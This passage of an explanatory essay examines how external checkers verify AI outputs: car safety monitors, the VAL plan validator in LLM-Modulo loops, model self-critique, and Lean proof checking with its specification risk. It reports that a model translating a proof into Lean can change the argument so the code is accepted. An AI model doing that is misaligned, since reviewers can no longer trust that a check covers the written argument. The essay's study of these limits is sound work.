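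Separate perception would help more. In the bus crash, a monitor that read the lidar directly would have had the correct position. NVIDIA describes its guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions" and includes perception among them. But recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image almost certainly takes a trained network, so deterministic rules may still depend on inputs that are not deterministic. The two systems in the Mercedes also share one set of cameras, radars and ultrasonic sensors, so something that blinds a sensor could affect both. NVIDIA told S&P Global that its software has tens of thousands of monitors for errors and corruption. These should help with faulty data, but a clean image that the network misreads may not trigger any of them.

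A monitor with its own perception can also detect obstacles that aren't there. Suppose it checks the car's plan ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly rejects one safe plan in a million. It will then intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. If each intervention means hard braking, the safety layer itself causes phantom braking. Engineers can require more evidence before the monitor brakes, but it will then miss more real obstacles.

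### When the brakes or the fallback fail

The result depends heavily on the braking assumptions. If the road is wet and the rear car in the example can brake at only 3 m/s², the safe distance is 62.4 meters. A car that kept the approved 43.2 meters would hit the stopped car in front at about 39 km/h. The front car may also stop faster than the formula allows, for example by hitting a concrete barrier. If it stopped instantly, the rear car would need about 68 meters.

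If we assume better brakes, the car drives more like a person, but the guarantee is weaker. If both cars are assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the required distance falls to 14.3 meters. As with the enforced access rules, a safe choice has to err on the strict side, which here means leaving long gaps that other drivers will often fill. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses monitors to test whether simulated cars move as the proof assumes. A similar monitor in a real car could detect that the car was slowing less than expected, though perhaps too late to restore the gap.

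The trusted controller also needs a safe fallback action. Stopping works when a car is following another along a road, but the Cruise car that stopped halfway through its turn was in the path of oncoming traffic. Stopped robotaxis have also blocked intersections and fire crews. Cummings describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's operations center.

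In the Mercedes, the final fallback is the driver, who has to keep both hands on the wheel. In *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets*, Lucas Bolster, who manages automated driving at Mercedes, says that taking the hands off lengthens reaction time. At 20 m/s, each extra second adds 20 meters before the car starts to brake. But drivers can still be inattentive with their hands on the wheel, and the automation bias found in doctors suggests that they may check less carefully once the system has driven well for months.

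Level 4 cars drive themselves under set conditions and can't rely on a driver. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, reports that Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA plan such cars with the same kind of parallel safety system but have given no date. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, found that none of NVIDIA's European projects was yet a full commercial service in October. NVIDIA intends to add a second onboard computer for Level 4 in case the main one fails, but the backup will still need to find a safe place to stop.

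## Plans and mathematical proofs with exact checkers

A verifier can test every step of a puzzle solution or a mathematical proof because it has the rules and the goal in writing. It needs no sensors, unlike a car's safety monitor, which has to estimate where the other cars are and can be wrong. Unless the verifier has a bug, it never approves an output that breaks the rules.

### Simulating a plan move by move

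Researchers in automated planning describe tasks in a formal language called PDDL. A task lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. VAL, a validation program, simulates a plan from the first action to the last. With *s*₀ for the starting facts and *a*ᵢ for the *i*-th action, it checks the preconditions at each step and then updates the facts:

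$$\text{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \big(s_{i-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_i)\big) \cup \text{add}(a_i)$$

The plan passes if no precondition fails and the last set of facts includes the goal.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting such a validator in a loop with a language model. The model generates a plan, the validator tests it, and any error report goes into the model's next prompt.

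Take three blocks. A and B stand on a table, and C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose the model proposes four moves:

| Move | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up B | Nothing on B: met | The hand holds B |
| 2. Put B on C | Nothing on C: met | B is on C, which is on A |
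| 3. Pick up A | Nothing on A: not met | VAL stops here |
| 4. Put A on B | Not tested | |

VAL reports that move 3 fails because A has a block on it. The model has to change the start of the plan, because by move 3 B is on top of C and the model can't take C off A. The new plan is to pick up C and put it on the table, pick up B and put it on C, then pick up A and put it on B. All six moves are legal and the last one completes the tower, so VAL accepts the plan.

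The feedback can be a bare rejection, a single error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. Kambhampati and colleagues also let language models comment on style, but every checker that tests correctness must approve the plan. People help write the rules for each kind of task and clarify each request, and the loop then runs without them.

### Early results with feedback

Early language models planned badly. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, on average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were legal and reached the goal. Feedback from automatic checkers helped, though by very different amounts:

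| Task | Model alone | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Block-stacking (GPT-4) | 34% | 82% |
| Block-stacking with disguised names (GPT-4) | 4% | About 10% |
| Travel planning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.7% | About 4% |

The 82% result was reached with up to 15 rounds of feedback, and the travel result with up to 10. The travel checkers tested, for example, whether a trip stayed within the user's budget. The success rate for travel planning rose about sixfold, but nearly all the requests still ended without an acceptable plan.

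Repeated guessing may explain much of the gain on blocks. If every guess had an independent 34% chance of passing, 15 guesses would solve 99.8% of the problems without any feedback. The actual figure was lower, so some problems must have been much harder for GPT-4 than others. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model could do well without any critique if it made many guesses and a sound verifier picked out a correct one. With an exact checker such as VAL, extra guesses take more time and computing but don't raise the risk of a false approval. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), specific error reports only occasionally helped correct a plan that was nearly right. The paper's main experiment instead used VAL-approved plans as training data.

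### Models as critics of their own plans

A language model that makes mistakes when checking plans is a poor substitute for VAL. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 both write plans and check them. It performed worse than when an external validator checked its plans, and it approved a notable number of faulty ones.

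A checker can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a color. It sometimes generated a correct coloring, failed to recognize that it was correct, and ended with a wrong one. The loop of generating and checking answers therefore did worse than taking GPT-4's first answer.

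The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) compares results on arithmetic, common sense, planning and code. Self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while external checks or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every comparison listed. Some of that feedback came from an "oracle" that stops the model as soon as its answer is right. Real users have no such oracle, so those results overstate the benefit of external feedback. The GPT-4 experiments are old, and current models are probably much better critics.

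### What reasoning models achieve alone

Language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including block puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools and got no feedback. A task counted as solved only if the plan validator VAL accepted the plan.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
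|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

In the second column, random names replace familiar words such as "truck" and "drive" to test whether a model relies on them. The change makes no difference to a conventional planner, and Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight puzzles from their structure, so memory may have helped. But it solved only seven fewer tasks on the four it never recognized. Newer models probably do better.

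VAL remains useful because Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, nearly a third. VAL finds an illegal move in one pass, while a user without it would have to find faulty plans by hand, and some plans run to hundreds of steps. If a model makes one illegal move per thousand steps on average, a plan of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of containing none.

Gemini and the planner, Scorpion Maidu, also have different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children, while the planner solved 23. On 45 tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner 31. Using the better of the two for each kind of task would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks. The planner also needs far less computing power. It typically finishes within seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialized chips. A language model is easier to justify when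 the request is in ordinary language or includes demands that PDDL can't express.

### When the planner's rules don't match the world

Kambhampati and colleagues are careful to say that a plan from the loop is "guaranteed correct by its model", meaning the rules VAL received. Those rules can be wrong. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, a truck carries a package from Paris to London. If the task lists the two cities as connected, VAL approves the drive, but the truck can still get stuck at the port because the driver lacks a customs form, a requirement nobody included in the task.

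Language models can help draft the rules, and Kambhampati and colleagues want experts to review the drafts. This review is important because a false rule makes VAL approve the same mistake every time it comes up, whereas a hallucination in one plan affects only that plan.

### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematical proofs have the advantage of not having to match the physical world. In Lean, the proof checker that Acar and Goldweber used, people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and results already proved.

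A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing them as 2*k* and 2*m*, where *k* and *m* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even. If a model writes 2*km* instead, the kernel rejects the step, however fluent or confident the wording, because 2*k* + 2*m* doesn't generally equal 2*km*.

A proof can also cite an earlier theorem. The checker accepts the citation only if the theorem exists in the code or its libraries, has its own checked proof, and justifies the step exactly. The citation look-up used for legal briefs doesn't check whether a cited case supports the argument.

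Errors in most proof-writing software don't endanger the result, because the kernel rechecks the output. According to Lean's reference manual, the ordinary check guards against incomplete proofs and accidental bugs in this software. A later version of the manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and sets out stricter checks for them. Things to look for include the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, and an added *axiom*, a statement that the code assumes without proof.

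The kernel has to be correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, mentions that Lean had a *soundness bug*, which can let a false proof through. Checking can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory checking it, but the check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

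Translating a proof into Lean can expose errors that model judges miss. GPT-5.6 Sol spent eight days translating almost all of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). On the second day it found gaps in two cases that several independent AI reviews had missed, and it then repaired them.

### Two AI-found proofs from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean.

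The theorem covers a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, which the official problem allows, but it doesn't settle what happens without a force. Anyone who relies on a Lean check therefore needs to know which statement the check covers. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved in November, with heavy use of AI, that the flow can also break down without a force, and that their proof has a Lean version too.

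The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The *diameter* of a polytope is the number of edges you may need to follow to get from one corner to another. A cube has six sides and a diameter of three. The conjecture held that a single polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides limits the diameter of every polytope. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026 (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

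In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because it had a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. The theorem is correct, but Huiberts explains that it matters little in practice because its model of optimization software is "a gross oversimplification". The textbook version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems, moves from corner to corner, so the disproof rules out a polynomial limit on that version's running time. Real software uses extra tricks, such as slightly changing the numbers in the problem, and needn't visit exact corners.

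A proof can also pass a checker without helping readers understand why the theorem is true. Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central statement about prime numbers, but the proof is enormous and exists only in Lean. Tao expects that mathematicians will need some time to work out its strategy.

### The written proof and the Lean proof can differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean check often doesn't verify the argument in the accompanying paper, because a model can change the argument while translating it to get the code accepted. They maintain that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the written argument needs a separate check.

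*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes an error in a proof drafted by ChatGPT. The draft paired numbers using a rule that was supposed to give each number a different partner, but sometimes gave two numbers the same one. The researchers discovered the error only after Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, had finished the Lean proof. They translated that proof back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked.

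Sometimes the Lean code covers only part of a paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume the main theorem was included. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers for errors within a day. None of the three had a Lean proof.

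### A checked proof of the wrong problem

Lean also can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this *specification risk*. Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. It is false in Lean because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

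That mistake would soon come to light, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A misstatement that makes the problem easier is more dangerous. In November 2025 Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Thomas Bloom explained that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which was roughly at the level of a competition problem, but apparently not the harder one from the original paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the later collections, in which case Aristotle's proof was correct but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask.

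*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, sorts misstatements by where the error arises:

| Origin | What went wrong | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The text was accurate and explicit, but the code differs | Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed |
| Missing detail | The text was accurate but left something open | Erdős problem 728 |
| Source | The text itself wasn't what its author intended | Erdős problem 124, if Bloom's guess is right |

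The website's wording of problem 728 was too vague to settle what Erdős had meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle first proved one reading of the problem, then proved a revised version two days later, after people had clarified the question.

A statement may also rest on more code than anyone has carefully checked. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the definitions needed to understand its statement take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

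Besides comparing candidate formulas, mathematicians can test a statement by proving simple facts that should follow from it. In *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), researchers used such tests after noticing that an existing Lean version of their problem accidentally allowed a zero. *AI4SLT* (2026) recommends looking for counterexamples before attempting a proof. In that project, three false statements survived several rounds of AI review, and the AI kept restructuring its unfinished proofs until a person constructed counterexamples.

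### Why medicine, law and policing rarely allow this

VAL can check a plan because people can specify exactly what each action requires and does, which nobody can do for most medical treatments. The same dose may help one patient and harm another, and the patient's record, which serves as the starting state, may leave out an allergy. A program can confirm that a treatment plan follows a guideline, but not that the patient will recover.

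Legal rules often contain words such as "reasonable", and courts may not decide what such a word covers until a dispute arises. To write such a rule in Lean, someone would have to decide its meaning in advance, and the two sides in a lawsuit would want different versions. Mathematicians rarely have this problem, because they largely agree on what counts as a valid step in a proof.

The police in Birmingham had to predict how visiting fans and local people would behave, which no set of rules can determine. Because the fans stayed away, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right, so nobody could even measure a verifier's error rate in such a case.

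Some parts of these decisions can be checked exactly. A program can compare a dose with a legal maximum, a filing date with a deadline or a football match with a fixture list. Kambhampati and colleagues point to NASA's mission planning, in which each reviewer, human or automated, can at best certify "no objection" from its own point of view. A plan can pass every review and still fail for a reason no reviewer was assigned to check.
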